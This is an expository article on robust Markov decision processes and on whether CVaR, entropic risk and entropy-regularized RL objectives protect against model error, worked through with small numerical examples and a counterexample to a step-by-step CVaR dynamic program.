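# Risk-sensitive and entropy-regularized objectives as protection against model error in reinforcement learning

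## Model error, worst-case training and the cheaper alternatives

Reinforcement learning is a family of methods for finding a good way to act in a task that runs over many steps. A designer specifies a reward, a program tries out actions, often in a simulator, and an optimizer adjusts the program's rule for choosing actions to maximize the average reward. A rule trained in a simulator may collect far less reward in the real environment if that environment responds differently, and the training score does not measure this loss.

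Robust reinforcement learning addresses model error directly by optimizing the policy for the worst model in a set. Two simpler changes to the objective may give some of the same protection. Risk-sensitive objectives put extra weight on bad outcomes, and entropy-regularized objectives add a bonus for randomness in the choice of action. Both need only the model the designer already has. Theorems connect each of them to some worst-case problem, but we need exact definitions to tell whether it is the one the designer cares about.

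### A decision problem with three states

The usual formal setting is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It has states, actions, a reward r(s, a) for taking action a in state s, and a transition kernel P, which gives the probability P(s′ | s, a) of each next state s′. A policy π assigns a probability to each action in each state. Running the policy produces a trajectory s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁, …. The return of the trajectory is its discounted sum of rewards, Σₜ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ), where the discount factor γ, a number below 1, makes later rewards count for less. The return is random because actions are drawn from π and next states from P, and ordinary reinforcement learning maximizes its expectation.

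The lecture notes *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) use a small example. From a starting state, action a₁ leads to a good state G with probability p and to a bad state B otherwise. Action a₂ swaps the two probabilities. Both G and B always lead back to the start. Visiting G gives a reward of 1, and nothing else gives any reward. To shorten the arithmetic, we stop the process after two round trips and drop the discounting, so the return is the number of visits to G.

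If the nominal model, the one used for training, has p = 0.6, always choosing a₁ earns 1.2 on average and always choosing a₂ earns 0.8, so training produces the policy that always chooses a₁. If the true value is p = 0.3, that policy earns 0.6 and always choosing a₂ would earn 1.4, so the error in p has made the worst policy look like the best. In larger problems the expected return depends on the transition probabilities in a much more complicated way, and Grand-Clément points out that a policy tuned to an estimated kernel may do badly even under kernels close to the estimate.

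### Optimizing for the worst model

A robust MDP replaces the single kernel with an uncertainty set 𝒰 of kernels and asks for

max over π of min over P in 𝒰 of E[ Σₜ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ) ],

where the expectation runs over trajectories under π and P. It helps to picture an adversary who sees the policy and then picks the kernel. In applications, 𝒰 often contains every kernel within some distance of an estimate from data.

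Let 𝒰 in the example be all values of p from 0.3 to 0.6. Action a₁ guarantees 0.6, which it earns at p = 0.3, and a₂ guarantees 0.8. Choosing between them with a fair coin before each trip earns 1.0 whatever p is. No policy can guarantee more, because every policy earns exactly 1.0 at p = 0.5. The coin toss is therefore the robust policy, although it earns 0.2 less than the best policy under the nominal model.

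That answer depends on one p governing both actions. If the adversary may pick a separate p for each action, a₁ reaches G with probability 0.3 and a₂ with probability 0.4. The coin then guarantees only 0.7, and the robust policy is to choose a₂ every time, which guarantees 0.8. Researchers call a set (s,a)-rectangular when the adversary chooses freely for every state-action pair, and s-rectangular when choices may be linked within a state but not across states. An unknown friction coefficient that affects every transition of a robot would link all the states, making the set non-rectangular. *On the Complexity of Robust Markov Decision Processes and Bisimulation Metrics* (Suilen and Pérez, 2026) describes how tying the adversary's choices together makes the robust value less pessimistic but the problem harder to solve.

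The expense shows up in the basic step of the solution method. Dynamic programming keeps an estimate v(s) of the return obtainable from each state and improves it by looking one step ahead. For an ordinary MDP the update is

v(s) ← max over a of Σ P(s′ | s, a) [ r(s, a) + γ v(s′) ], summed over next states s′.

For an s-rectangular robust MDP it becomes

v(s) ← max over π of min over P in 𝒰 of Σ π(a | s) P(s′ | s, a) [ r(s, a) + γ v(s′) ], summed over a and s′.

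Every update at every state now contains an optimization over models. A bound by Zhong and Ye (2026), in *Linear Programming Representations and Strongly Polynomial Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes*, makes the surcharge visible. With S states, A state–action pairs and a fixed discount factor, robust policy iteration on (s,a)-rectangular sets with linear constraints needs on the order of

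(A − S + 1) × [ (1 + G)(S³ + C_in) + C_out ]

arithmetic operations and comparisons. C_in is the price of finding the worst model when each state has a single action to check, and C_out is the price when every state–action pair needs checking. The number G controls how many rounds it takes to find the worst case of a fixed policy.

For several common kinds of set, these quantities are polynomial, and Suilen and Pérez had already shown that (s,a)-rectangular problems with linear constraints take polynomial time at a fixed discount factor. In practice, however, the inner problem must be solved repeatedly, and *Policy Gradient for Rectangular Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2023) notes that evaluating each robust update can still be prohibitive. The entropy bonus looks attractive by comparison because regularized problems have the same complexity as ordinary ones, according to Derman, Men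 and colleagues (2023) in *Twice Regularized Markov Decision Processes*.

Without rectangularity, even finding the worst kernel for a fixed policy is NP-hard in general, meaning that a fast general method would give fast methods for a huge class of problems that computer scientists believe have none. Grand-Clément's proof, adapted from earlier work, uses a map of n towns joined by one-way roads. The agent has no choices, and the adversary sets the probability of following each road. The probabilities into each town must sum to 1, as must those out of it. Each visit to the home town gives a reward of 1, so the adversary wants the traveller to come back as rarely as possible. The constraint caps the average time between visits at n steps, and the adversary can reduce the expected discounted reward to its theoretical minimum, 1/(1 − γⁿ), only if the roads permit a tour through every town exactly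 once. Deciding whether such a tour exists is a classic NP-hard problem. *Policy Gradient Algorithms for Robust MDPs with Non-Rectangular Uncertainty Sets* (2023) states that, unless P = NP, no algorithm can approximate the worst-case value to within ε in time polynomial in the input size and log(1/ε).

Some structured uncertainty sets keep the problem tractable. If all transitions are fixed mixtures of a few shared distributions, and the adversary chooses those distributions independently, the problem reduces to an (s,a)-rectangular one, provided rewards do not depend on the next state. If they do, the problem is NP-hard even with a single shared distribution. Another tractable approach limits the adversary to k departures from the nominal kernel along a trajectory. Dynamic programming then works if the state includes a counter of past departures, but the agent must be able to observe the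 departures, which Grand-Clément regards as an important limitation. For large problems, practitioners mostly train a second optimizer to search for harmful disturbances instead.

### Penalizing bad outcomes

Risk measures keep the nominal model but change how the objective scores outcomes. By convention, they apply to costs, which the agent tries to minimize. Let Z be the cost of a trajectory, which in the example is the number of visits to B. If the agent always chooses a₁ and p = 0.6, Z is 0, 1 or 2 with probabilities 0.36, 0.48 and 0.16, and its mean is 0.8.

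Conditional value-at-risk at level α, written CVaR_α(Z), is the average cost over the worst fraction α of cases. Take α = 0.25. The worst quarter contains all of the 16% of cases that cost 2, plus 9 percentage points of those that cost 1:

CVaR at 0.25 = (0.16 × 2 + 0.09 × 1) / 0.25 = 1.64.

The middle group has to be divided because averaging over every case with a cost of at least 1 would include 64% of the cases instead of only the worst quarter, and would give 1.25.

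A second expression for the same number comes from Rockafellar and Uryasev, in *Optimization of conditional value-at-risk*, who developed it for financial portfolios:

CVaR_α(Z) = min over w of { w + (1/α) E[ (Z − w)⁺ ] },

where (x)⁺ is x if x is positive and 0 otherwise. In the example, w = 0 gives 3.2, w = 1 gives 1 + 4 × 0.16 = 1.64, and w = 2 gives 2. The minimum is at w = 1, which is the value-at-risk: the smallest threshold that the cost stays within in at least 75% of cases. The formula earns its keep in optimization. The worst quarter of cases changes whenever the policy changes, and the formula replaces that moving tail with an ordinary expectation and one extra number to minimize over. Chow, Tamar and colleagues (2015), in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making*, brought the measure to MDPs with a solution method that has error guarantees. At α = 1 CVaR is the plain mean, and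 as α shrinks towards 0 it approaches the largest possible cost.

Exponential utility is smoother. Instead of cutting off a tail, it applies the function exp(θZ) to the cost, so that each further unit of cost hurts more than the last. Taking a logarithm brings the result back to units of cost and gives the entropic risk:

(1/θ) log E[ exp(θZ) ], with θ > 0.

For small θ, this is roughly the mean plus θ/2 times the variance. For a₁ at p = 0.6, it equals 1.05 at θ = 1 and 1.44 at θ = 3, and it approaches 2, the worst outcome, as θ grows. In the notes, Grand-Clément states both measures for returns, with the signs reversed and the average taken over the lowest returns.

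### Paying for randomness

Entropy measures how spread out a probability distribution is. For the action choice in state s it is

H(π(· | s)) = −Σ π(a | s) log π(a | s), summed over actions.

A policy that always picks the same action has entropy 0, and a fair coin between two actions has log 2, about 0.69. Maximum-entropy reinforcement learning (MaxEnt RL) adds this quantity to the reward at every step:

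maximize E[ Σₜ γᵗ ( r(sₜ, aₜ) + λ H(π(· | sₜ)) ) ].

The temperature λ controls how strongly the objective penalizes predictable actions. In the example, a₁ raises the expected reward of a trip by 0.2 at p = 0.6, so the optimal odds of a₁ against a₂ are exp(0.2/λ) to 1. At λ = 0.2 the policy picks a₁ with probability 0.73, and as λ grows this probability approaches 0.5. The bonus applies only to the entropy of the actions, which can be high even when the entropy of the states the policy visits is low, and vice versa.

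A related quantity compares two distributions. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of Q from P is

KL(Q ‖ P) = Σ Q(x) log( Q(x) / P(x) ).

The KL divergence of Q from P is 0 when Q and P agree, and infinite when Q gives positive probability to something that P rules out. It is not symmetric. For the outcomes of one trip at p = 0.3 and at p = 0.6, it is 0.184 in one direction and 0.192 in the other. Below, it measures how far an adversary has moved a model.

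### Bad luck and a wrong model

Even if a traveller knows that p is 0.6, choosing a₁ twice may lead to B twice. This randomness within a correct model is called aleatoric uncertainty. Not knowing whether p is 0.6 or 0.3 is epistemic uncertainty, which is uncertainty about the model itself. CVaR, entropic risk and the entropy bonus, as defined above, are all based on the nominal kernel and include no term for the chance that it is wrong.

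In *Dynamic Programming for Epistemic Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes*, Benyamine, Grand-Clément and colleagues (2026) distinguish protection against bad luck from protection against ignorance of the transition kernel. For bad luck, they fix the kernel and apply a risk measure to the random return. For ignorance, they treat the kernel as random, take the expected return under each possible kernel, and then apply the risk measure to those expectations. Robust MDPs are the extreme case of the second approach, in which the risk measure is the lowest expected return.

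The two aims can lead to different policies, as the three-state example shows. The entries below are costs, so lower is better. In the last two columns, p can range from 0.3 to 0.6.

| Policy | Mean at p = 0.6 | CVaR at α = 0.25, p = 0.6 | Worst mean, one p for both actions | Worst mean, separate p for each action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always a₁ | 0.80 | 1.64 | 1.40 | 1.40 |
| MaxEnt, λ = 0.2 | 0.91 | 1.82 | 1.18 | 1.35 |
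| Fair coin | 1.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 1.30 |
| Always a₂ | 1.20 | 2.00 | 1.20 | 1.20 |

CVaR picks the same policy as the plain mean for every α, because a₁ is the better choice on every trip under the nominal model. The entropy bonus moves the policy towards a coin flip between the two actions, which helps if both actions share the same p. If each action has its own p, the robust choice is a₂, and no positive λ produces that policy. One toy problem can't establish anything general about either method, but this one shows that an objective can be cautious about outcomes without being cautious about model error.

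In the first row, however, the CVaR of 1.64 is higher than 1.40, the mean cost of a₁ at p = 0.3. Chow and colleagues proved that CVaR equals the worst expected cost over a particular set of altered models, which here includes p = 0.3. The CVaR is therefore a valid upper bound on the mean cost under this model error, even though minimizing it leaves the policy unchanged.

Applying CVaR directly to the unknown kernel might avoid the detour, but it generally rules out dynamic programming over the original states. Benyamine and colleagues show that, among risk measures that depend only on the distribution of the values and never rank a uniformly better result lower, only three kinds of objective are compatible with it: the worst case, the best case and the average. When a single unknown kernel holds for the whole run, optimizing a percentile across kernels is NP-hard, and they list the complexity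 for CVaR and entropic risk across kernels as unknown. Other methods address both chance and uncertainty about the model. *RASR* (2022) uses entropic risk and a closely related measure, and *Risk-Averse Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning* (2021) applies CVaR to a return whose randomness comes from both sources. These methods need a probability distribution over models, which the less computationally demanding objectives do not.

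### What a claim of implicit robustness has to supply

When an objective is defined using only one model, claiming that it protects against model error requires a theorem that specifies the uncertainty set. "Robust to perturbations" is too vague because, as the last two columns of the table show, the same interval for p leads to different best policies depending on whether the adversary may treat the actions separately. The designer should also be able to compute the set's size from α, θ or λ, in order to check whether the set contains the errors that are likely in practice.

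It also matters whether the theorem gives an equality or a lower bound. Derman and colleagues prove that, for any policy, the worst-case value over a suitable uncertainty set equals the nominal value with a penalty built from that set, so optimizing one optimizes the other. Their result also shows that a penalty on the policy alone, such as an entropy bonus, corresponds to uncertain rewards under known dynamics. Covering uncertain transitions requires a further term that depends on the value function. A lower bound is weaker than an equality. Raising it raises the guaranteed return, but the bound may lie far below the true worst case, and the policy with the best bound need not have the best worst-case value.

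With entropy bonuses, the robustness guarantee may apply to a different reward from the one used in training. In the theorem on dynamics errors in *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems* (Eysenbach and Levine, 2021), the policy trains on the logarithm of the reward plus an entropy term, but the guarantee is for the original reward. Changing the reward in this way can hide the difficulty of the robust problem. *If MaxEnt RL is the Answer, What is the Question?* (2019) proves that for any collection of reward functions there is a single reward whose MaxEnt solution is the robust policy for the whole collection. But that reward is the logarithm of the robust policy's own action probabilities, so writing it down requires having already solved the robust problem, as the paper acknowledges.

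## CVaR as a worst case over reweighted trajectories

CVaR starts from one model and averages its worst outcomes. A different calculation gives the same number. An adversary changes the probabilities of the outcomes, and the designer takes an ordinary mean. The adversary multiplies the probability of each outcome ω by a factor ξ(ω) between 0 and 1/α. The factors must average 1 under the nominal probabilities, so that the new probabilities still sum to 1. Then

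CVaR_α(Z) = max over ξ of E[ ξ Z ].

This is the dual representation of CVaR. Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula gives half of the proof in one line. For any threshold w and any permitted ξ,

E[ ξ Z ] = w + E[ ξ (Z − w) ] ≤ w + (1/α) E[ (Z − w)⁺ ],

because the factors average 1 and none exceeds 1/α. The smallest value of the right-hand side is CVaR, so the adversary cannot do better than CVaR. To reach it, the adversary gives the costliest outcomes the full factor 1/α until the new probabilities add up to 1, and gives the cheapest outcomes nothing.

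For the traveller who always chooses a₁ at p = 0.6, setting α = 0.25 lets a trajectory's probability grow by a factor of at most 4. In the worst case, the probability of two visits to B rises from 0.16 to 0.64, one visit gets the remaining 0.36, and zero visits get 0. The mean cost is then 2 × 0.64 + 0.36 = 1.64, which is the CVaR computed earlier. *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions* (Godbout and Durand, 2025) describes 1/α as a perturbation budget.

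### One budget for the whole trajectory

In an MDP the outcome is a whole trajectory, and reweighting trajectories is not obviously the same thing as getting the transition kernel wrong. Chow and colleagues connected the two in their Proposition 1. Fix a policy, so that the process becomes a chain with transition probabilities Pₜ(xₜ | xₜ₋₁). At each step the adversary multiplies these by factors δₜ(xₜ | xₜ₋₁), and the results must still be probabilities. Along every trajectory, the factors must satisfy

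δ₁(x₁ | x₀) × δ₂(x₂ | x₁) × … × δ_T(x_T | x_{T−1}) ≤ η.

According to the proposition, the highest expected cost within this budget equals the CVaR of the nominal cost at level α = 1/η.

The proof uses the fact that a trajectory's probability is the product of its transition probabilities. Multiplying each transition probability by its δ therefore multiplies the trajectory's probability by the product of the δ's. This product lies between 0 and η and averages 1, as the dual representation requires. The proof also has to get from a reweighting of trajectories back to changed transitions. Grand-Clément does this with the chain rule, by dividing the new probability of a history followed by state s′ by the new probability of the history alone, which gives the altered probability of moving to s′.

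For example, a robot takes two steps and slips at each with probability 0.1. Slipping twice costs 100, and anything less costs nothing, so the nominal expected cost is 0.01 × 100 = 1. At α = 0.2 the budget is 5, so the adversary can raise the probability of two slips from 0.01 to 0.05, and the CVaR is 5. The result is the same however the adversary divides the budget between the steps. Raising the first slip probability to 0.5 and leaving the second at 0.1 gives 0.05, and so does raising both to about 0.224.

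CVaR at level α = 0.2 bounds the expected cost under every model that makes no trajectory more than five times as likely as the nominal model does. The factor of five is 1/α, so the designer can tell from α how large the set of covered models is.

The shared budget works well for errors that occur once or twice but poorly for persistent ones. If the model is wrong by the same factor c at each of T steps, the guarantee holds only if cᵀ ≤ η. If the traveller's true p is 0.3 instead of 0.6, each visit to B is 1.75 times as likely as in the nominal model. Over two trips the factor is at most 3.06, within the budget of 4, so the CVaR bounds the true mean. Over ten trips the factor reaches 269. CVaR at α = 0.25 is then 5.94 visits to B, below the true mean of 7, so the bound fails even though the error in p is unchanged. To guarantee the bound over ten trips, the designer would need α of about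 0.004.

The set of permitted models also depends on the policy, because the constraint applies only to trajectories that the policy can produce. Suppose that a₁ always leads to B, which multiplies the trajectory's probability by 2.5 each time. If a traveller chooses a₁ twice, the product is 6.25, which exceeds a budget of 4, but if they choose a₁ and then a₂, it is only 2.5. Comparing the CVaRs of two policies therefore means comparing worst cases over two different sets of models. A robust MDP uses one set for all policies, so the policy with the lowest CVaR need not be the robust choice for any set the designer had in mind.

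### Reapplying CVaR at every step

An alternative is to apply CVaR to each transition, working backwards from the end. In the two-step chain, suppose the first slip has happened. The remaining cost is 100 with probability 0.1, so its CVaR at α = 0.2 is 50. At the start, the robot faces a value of 50 with probability 0.1, and applying CVaR again gives 25. This is the expected cost when the adversary raises the probability of each slip to 0.5.

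| | Nominal model | One budget of 5 for the trajectory | Budget of 5 at each step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of two slips | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| Largest factor on a trajectory | 1 | 5 | 25 |
| Expected cost | 1 | 5 | 25 |

Osogami (2012), in *Robustness and risk-sensitivity in Markov decision processes*, proved that this iterated version corresponds to a rectangular robust MDP. In the robust problem, the adversary may choose any transition probabilities with

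p(s′ | s, a) ≤ p₀(s′ | s, a) / α

at every state and action, where p₀ is the nominal kernel. The theorem covers finite horizons and costs that are fixed once the state and action are known. It gives the two problems the same optimal action in every state. The reason is that CVaR shifts by a constant when the cost does, so the cost already incurred can come outside the risk measure. What remains at each step is the CVaR of the next state's value, which by the dual representation is a maximum over the set above. Both problems then have the same dynamic programming equation.

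The extra caution can change decisions. If the robot could avoid the chain by taking a detour that always costs 10, the nominal mean and static CVaR would both favour the chain, at 1 and 5, while iterated CVaR would favour the detour. The detour is the better choice if the true slip probability at both steps is above 0.316. An error that large multiplies the simulator's slip probability by more than 3.16 at each step, and so multiplies the probability of slipping twice by more than 10, which only the rectangular set allows. If the floor is slipperier everywhere than the simulator assumed, the iterated measure leads to the right choice. If errors are rare and isolated, it protects against an unlikely coincidence of errors at both steps. Chow and colleagues call the iterated measure very conservative because the worst can happen at every step.

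Osogami was also dissatisfied with a single parameter, because the adversary gives good outcomes probability 0 when α is small, and the set may be too small to be useful when α is near 1. The paper extends the equivalence to weighted averages of CVaR at several levels. An equal mix of the mean and CVaR at 0.2 raises the probability of each slip in the chain to 0.3 and gives an iterated cost of 9. A further theorem lets the adversary reweight random costs as well as transitions. Bäuerle and Glauner (2020), in *Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes and their Connection to Risk Measures*, derive other cases in which a robust problem is equivalent to minimizing a risk measure, with continuous state spaces and unbounded costs.

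The value of iterated CVaR depends on when the randomness occurs, which Grand-Clément treats as one of its main problems. If a single draw imposed the cost of 100 with probability 0.01, iterated CVaR would be 5. Splitting that draw into two slips raises it to 25, although the distribution of the total cost is identical. A designer who refines a simulator's time step may therefore make a policy more cautious without changing α. Under fairly general assumptions, the only coherent risk measures (the class that includes CVaR) that avoid this dependence are the mean and the worst possible outcome.

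### An adversary with a memory

The proof by Chow and colleagues lets the factor vary freely from one trajectory to another, which in general requires an adversary who remembers the history. But they write the factors as δₜ(xₜ | xₜ₋₁), which suggests an adversary who sees only the current state and the time.

The three-state example shows the gap. Let p = 0.5 be the probability that each of the two trips leads to B, and let α = 0.8, which gives a budget of 1.25. The nominal mean cost is 1 and the CVaR is 1.25. To reach 1.25, the adversary raises the probability of B on the first trip to 0.625. If the traveller visits B, the budget is used up and the probability on the second trip stays at 0.5. If not, some budget remains, and the adversary raises the second probability to 0.833. The traveller is back at the start before the second trip in either case, so an adversary without memory has to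 use the same probability after both histories and can raise the mean cost to at most 1.125. If the adversary must also use the same kernel for both trips, as a fixed but inaccurate simulator would, the maximum is 1.118.

The equality in Proposition 1 therefore holds for history-dependent changes to the kernel. In ordinary model error, the real kernel differs from the model's but is fixed, and CVaR is an upper bound on the worst expected cost within the budget. This is still a guarantee, but a looser one than one might expect from the notation. Grand-Clément writes the history dependence into the constraint and classes the resulting set as non-rectangular because the product links different states and times.

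*Provably Efficient Sample Complexity for Robust CMDP* (2025) gives a related example for constrained problems, where a policy must collect a minimum amount of some utility and keeps a running count of how much it still needs. Two equally likely routes lead to the same state, which has one uncertain transition. Raising that transition's probability p increases the expected utility after one route and decreases it after the other. If an adversary must choose the same p for both routes, the expected utility stays at 0.5. If the adversary can see the running count and choose p anywhere from 0.3 to 0.7 in response, the expected utility falls to 0.4.

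### Random actions and impossible events

Proposition 1 is about transitions, but a trajectory also includes the policy's actions. When the policy is stochastic, reweighting trajectories changes how often it takes each action. Godbout and Durand consider only deterministic policies, partly to keep the environment's randomness separate from the policy's.

When p = 0.6 and the traveller tosses a fair coin to choose between a₁ and a₂, two visits to B have probability 0.25. At α = 0.25 the adversary can therefore make two visits certain, so the CVaR is 2. But this reweighting also biases the coin, so that the traveller chooses a₁ on only 40% of trips. If the coin stays fair and the adversary can use the same budget only on transitions, the highest expected cost is 1.89. We don't expect a deployed policy's random number generator to become biased towards bad outcomes, so CVaR penalizes a random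 policy for a risk it doesn't face. This also helps explain why CVaR tends to discourage the randomness that an entropy bonus rewards.

The more serious limit is that the adversary can make a rare event common but cannot introduce an event that the nominal model rules out, because zero times any factor is still zero. If the simulator has no slipping, the two-step chain has a CVaR of 0 at every α, however slippery the real floor is. Under deterministic dynamics, a deterministic policy and a fixed starting state, only one trajectory is possible. Its factor must be 1, so CVaR equals the cost of that trajectory, and training with CVaR adds nothing to ordinary training. If only the policy is random, the adversary can change only the action probabilities.

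Severely underestimating the probability of a slip is nearly as bad. If the simulator puts each slip at 0.001 and the true probability is 0.1, the true expected cost is 1, but the simulator's CVaR at α = 0.2 is 0.0005. Covering the error would take a budget of 10,000. CVaR can only give more weight to bad outcomes that the designer's model already includes, so its protection depends on how well the designer guessed what might go wrong.

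### Putting a distribution over models

The natural fix is to draw the kernel for each run from a prior, the designer's distribution over models. *Risk-Averse Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning* proves a counterpart of Proposition 1 for this setting. The adversary now chooses a factor for each model as well as for each transition, and the product of these factors along any trajectory must not exceed 1/α.

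Suppose the designer gives equal probability to a floor without slipping and a floor where each step slips with probability 0.1. The mean cost is 0.5. At α = 0.2, the adversary can multiply a trajectory's probability by up to 5. It can use a factor of 2 to make the slippery floor certain and the remaining factor of 2.5 to make slips more likely, which gives a CVaR of 2.5. The CVaR was 0 when the designer considered only the floor without slipping.

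The prior also handles persistent errors, because the adversary needs to reweight only once to switch models. In the ten-trip example, let p be 0.6 or 0.3 with equal probability. Reweighting by a factor of 2 makes p = 0.3 certain for the whole run, however many trips follow, so CVaR at any α up to 0.5 is at least the true mean of 7. Averaging the models into a single kernel loses this benefit, because it treats errors that occur together as independent.

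An experiment in the same 2021 paper tested that difference with a betting game. A player starts with 10 units of money and may bet over six rounds. The prior for the chance of winning averages 10/11, but it puts most of its weight near 0 and 1, so a player who loses once will probably lose again. With α = 0.03, a planner that used the averaged kernel ended with nothing in the worst 3% of its 2,000 games. The same planning method applied to the full prior kept all 10 units in its worst 3%, but its overall average was 10 units, compared with 15.7 for the first planner, and it took 8,620 seconds to compute rather than 62. A faster approximate search over the full prior ended with 9.98 units in its worst 3%.

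The experiment drew its test games from the same prior the planner used, so it measures the value of a correct prior and gives little evidence about how the planner performs with a wrong one. The limit on impossible events also applies to models. The adversary can give more weight to a model the designer considered unlikely, but it can't give any to a model the designer left out.

### CVaR inside a robust problem

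The remaining possibility is to ask for both protections outright. Ni and Lai (2024), in *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with Conditional Value-at-Risk*, minimize the highest CVaR over a rectangular set of kernels:

min over π of max over P in 𝒰 of CVaR_α(Z).

In the paper's simplest case, the adversary may multiply any transition probability by up to K. The paper concludes that the problem reduces to ordinary CVaR at the smaller level α/K, so existing methods can solve it. This is correct for a single step, but over several steps it treats a limit on each transition as a limit on the whole trajectory. In the two-step chain with K = 2 and α = 0.2, the adversary can raise the probability of each slip to 0.2, which gives two slips a probability of 0.04. The CVaR of that model is 20, whereas the original model's CVaR at α/K = 0.1 is 10. Over T steps, the combined factor on a trajectory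 can reach Kᵀ/α, so the underestimate can grow with the horizon.

Real robust problems with CVaR are unlikely to be so easy to solve. *Reward Objectives for Robust (PO)MDPs* (Latha, Žikelić and colleagues, 2026) shows that (s,a)-rectangular robust MDPs whose uncertainty sets have finitely many corners are equivalent to games in which two players take turns. The translation preserves the whole reward distribution up to a fixed scale, so it works for CVaR as well as for the mean. For total or long-run average reward, deciding whether the agent can guarantee a given CVaR is at least as hard as solving simple stochastic games, for which no polynomial-time algorithm is known.

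Ni and Lai's second proposal replaces K with a budget κ(x, a) for each state and action, between 1 and a fixed maximum. The budget can therefore vary with how much the designer trusts the simulator, which may be more on a dry floor than on ice, or more for slow movements than for fast ones. The resulting risk measure, NCVaR, caps the reweighting factor at κ/α instead of 1/α. This addresses a weakness of CVaR, whose single α does not reflect where the model is likely to be wrong.

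The method for computing it has the same flaw as the reduction. It tracks how much of the original 1/α the adversary has used, but does not accumulate the additional κ from each step. With κ = 2 everywhere, it again returns 10 for the two-step chain instead of 20. In the paper's tests on a 64 by 53 grid with 80 obstacles, allowing κ to vary between 1 and 2 produced more cautious routes. The tests show the planned routes and their computed values but do not run the policies under altered transitions, so they could not have exposed the shortfall. The method also builds on Chow and colleagues' algorithm for optimizing CVaR, which a later counterexample showed can return a suboptimal policy.

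## Why optimizing CVaR step by step can fail

By duality, a fixed policy's CVaR equals its worst expected cost within the adversary's budget. But training has to find the best policy, and ordinary dynamic programming can't do this for CVaR because the best action in a given state can depend on what happened earlier. The worst fifth of all runs is not made up of the worst fifth of what follows each state. A robot that has already had an accident may be in the tail whatever it does next, while a robot in the same state that has had no accident may still be able to stay out of it.

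Many later methods built on a dynamic program that Chow and colleagues proposed to solve this problem, but the proof that it is optimal contains an error.

### A budget that travels with the state

The counterexample below uses rewards, so from here on CVaR is the average of the lowest returns, and the adversary tries to lower it. The method starts from a decomposition by Pflug and Pichler. Let R be the return still to come after the current step. For a fixed policy that takes action a in state s,

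CVaR_y(R | s) = min over ξ of Σ P(s′ | s, a) ξ(s′) CVaR_{yξ(s′)}(R | s′), summed over s′.

The factors ξ(s′) lie between 0 and 1/y and average 1, as in the dual representation. What is new is that the level on the right-hand side changes with ξ(s′), so if the adversary doubles the probability of moving to s′, the level there doubles too. The running level y tracks how much the adversary can still distort the probabilities. It can multiply the probability of the rest of the trajectory by up to 1/y, and at y = 1 it can no longer change the probabilities.

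Suppose that two slips in the two-slip chain now give a return of −100, that α = 0.2, and that the adversary doubles the probability of the first slip to 0.2. The CVaR level after that slip also doubles, to 0.4. At that level, a 10% chance of losing 100 has a CVaR of −25. Multiplying this by the 0.2 probability of the first slip gives −5, which equals the static CVaR.

To choose actions as well, Chow and colleagues treated the pair (s, y) as the state and applied the CVaR Bellman operator:

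V(s, y) ← max over a of { r(s, a) + γ min over ξ of Σ P(s′ | s, a) ξ(s′) V(s′, y ξ(s′)) }.

According to their theorems, repeating this update converges to the optimal CVaR for every starting state and every level at once, and an agent can act optimally by tracking y and taking the maximizing action. Because y is continuous, the algorithm stores V at a few levels and interpolates between them. The interpolation error is supposed to vanish as the levels get closer together. The inner minimization is a linear program. On a grid with 3,312 states and 21 levels, the computation took about two hours.

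### The order of the maximum and the minimum

Hau, Delage and colleagues (2023) showed in *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* that the step-by-step update can overestimate the optimal CVaR. The true problem is a maximum over policies of a minimum over reweightings, so the agent commits to a policy before the adversary chooses the weights. The update puts the maximization over later actions inside the minimization, so the agent chooses those actions after the adversary has chosen the weights. Moving second cannot hurt the agent, so the computed value is never below the true optimum.

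Their counterexample has a single decision. The process starts in state 1 or state 2 with equal probability, and α = 0.5. In state 1, the agent chooses between a gamble, with a reward of −50 with probability 0.4 and 100 with probability 0.6, and a safe action with a reward of 0. The reward in state 2 is always 10.

With the safe action, the worst half of the runs are those that start in state 1, so the CVaR is 0. With the gamble, the worst half consists of the 20% of runs that lose 50 and another 30% that earn 10, so the CVaR is (0.2 × (−50) + 0.3 × 10) / 0.5 = −14. Randomizing between the two actions cannot give a higher CVaR than the better action, so the optimal CVaR is 0.

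In the decomposition, the adversary first chooses a weight ζ for state 1. Because the starting probability and α are both 0.5, the running level in state 1 is also ζ, so the gamble is worth its CVaR at level ζ. At ζ = 0.6, for example, the worst 60% of outcomes are the 40% that lose plus 20 percentage points of wins, and together they average 0. The total is 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4.

| Weight ζ on state 1 | Value with the gamble | Value with the safe action | Larger of the two |
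|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.4 | −14 | 6 | 6 |
| 0.6 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 1 | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| Minimum | −14 | 0 | 4 |

The values change linearly between these rows, so the last row gives the true minima. The correct calculation takes the minimum of each policy's column and then picks the larger of these minima, which is 0. The dynamic program takes the larger value in each row and then picks the smallest of these, which is 4. The adversary's best choice against the safe policy is to make state 1 certain, but in the dynamic program the agent would respond by switching to the gamble, which is worth 40 at that weight. A real agent cannot switch in this way, because the weight exists only in the calculation and the agent cannot observe it in state 1.

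A result of 4 would mean that the policy earns at least 4 on average in every model that makes no trajectory more than twice as likely. A model that always starts in state 1 meets this condition, but the safe policy earns 0 in it. Adding more levels does not help, because the algorithm converges to the wrong number.

The figure of 4 is, however, the best expected return that any policy can guarantee against an adversary that can alter the start and the gamble but not the agent's own coin tosses. One policy that achieves it tosses a biased coin in state 1 and gambles one time in ten. Its expected return is 10 − 15q, where q is the probability of starting in state 1 and facing a gamble that would lose. Nominally q is 0.2, and the adversary can at most double it, so the policy guarantees exactly 4. The policy's CVaR is only −1.4, because CVaR also lets the adversary change the coin's odds. In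 this example, then, the dynamic program finds the best guarantee against errors in the environment alone, but not the random policy that achieves it. The program returns a deterministic policy, and the two actions tie at the level it computes for state 1, so that policy may gamble there.

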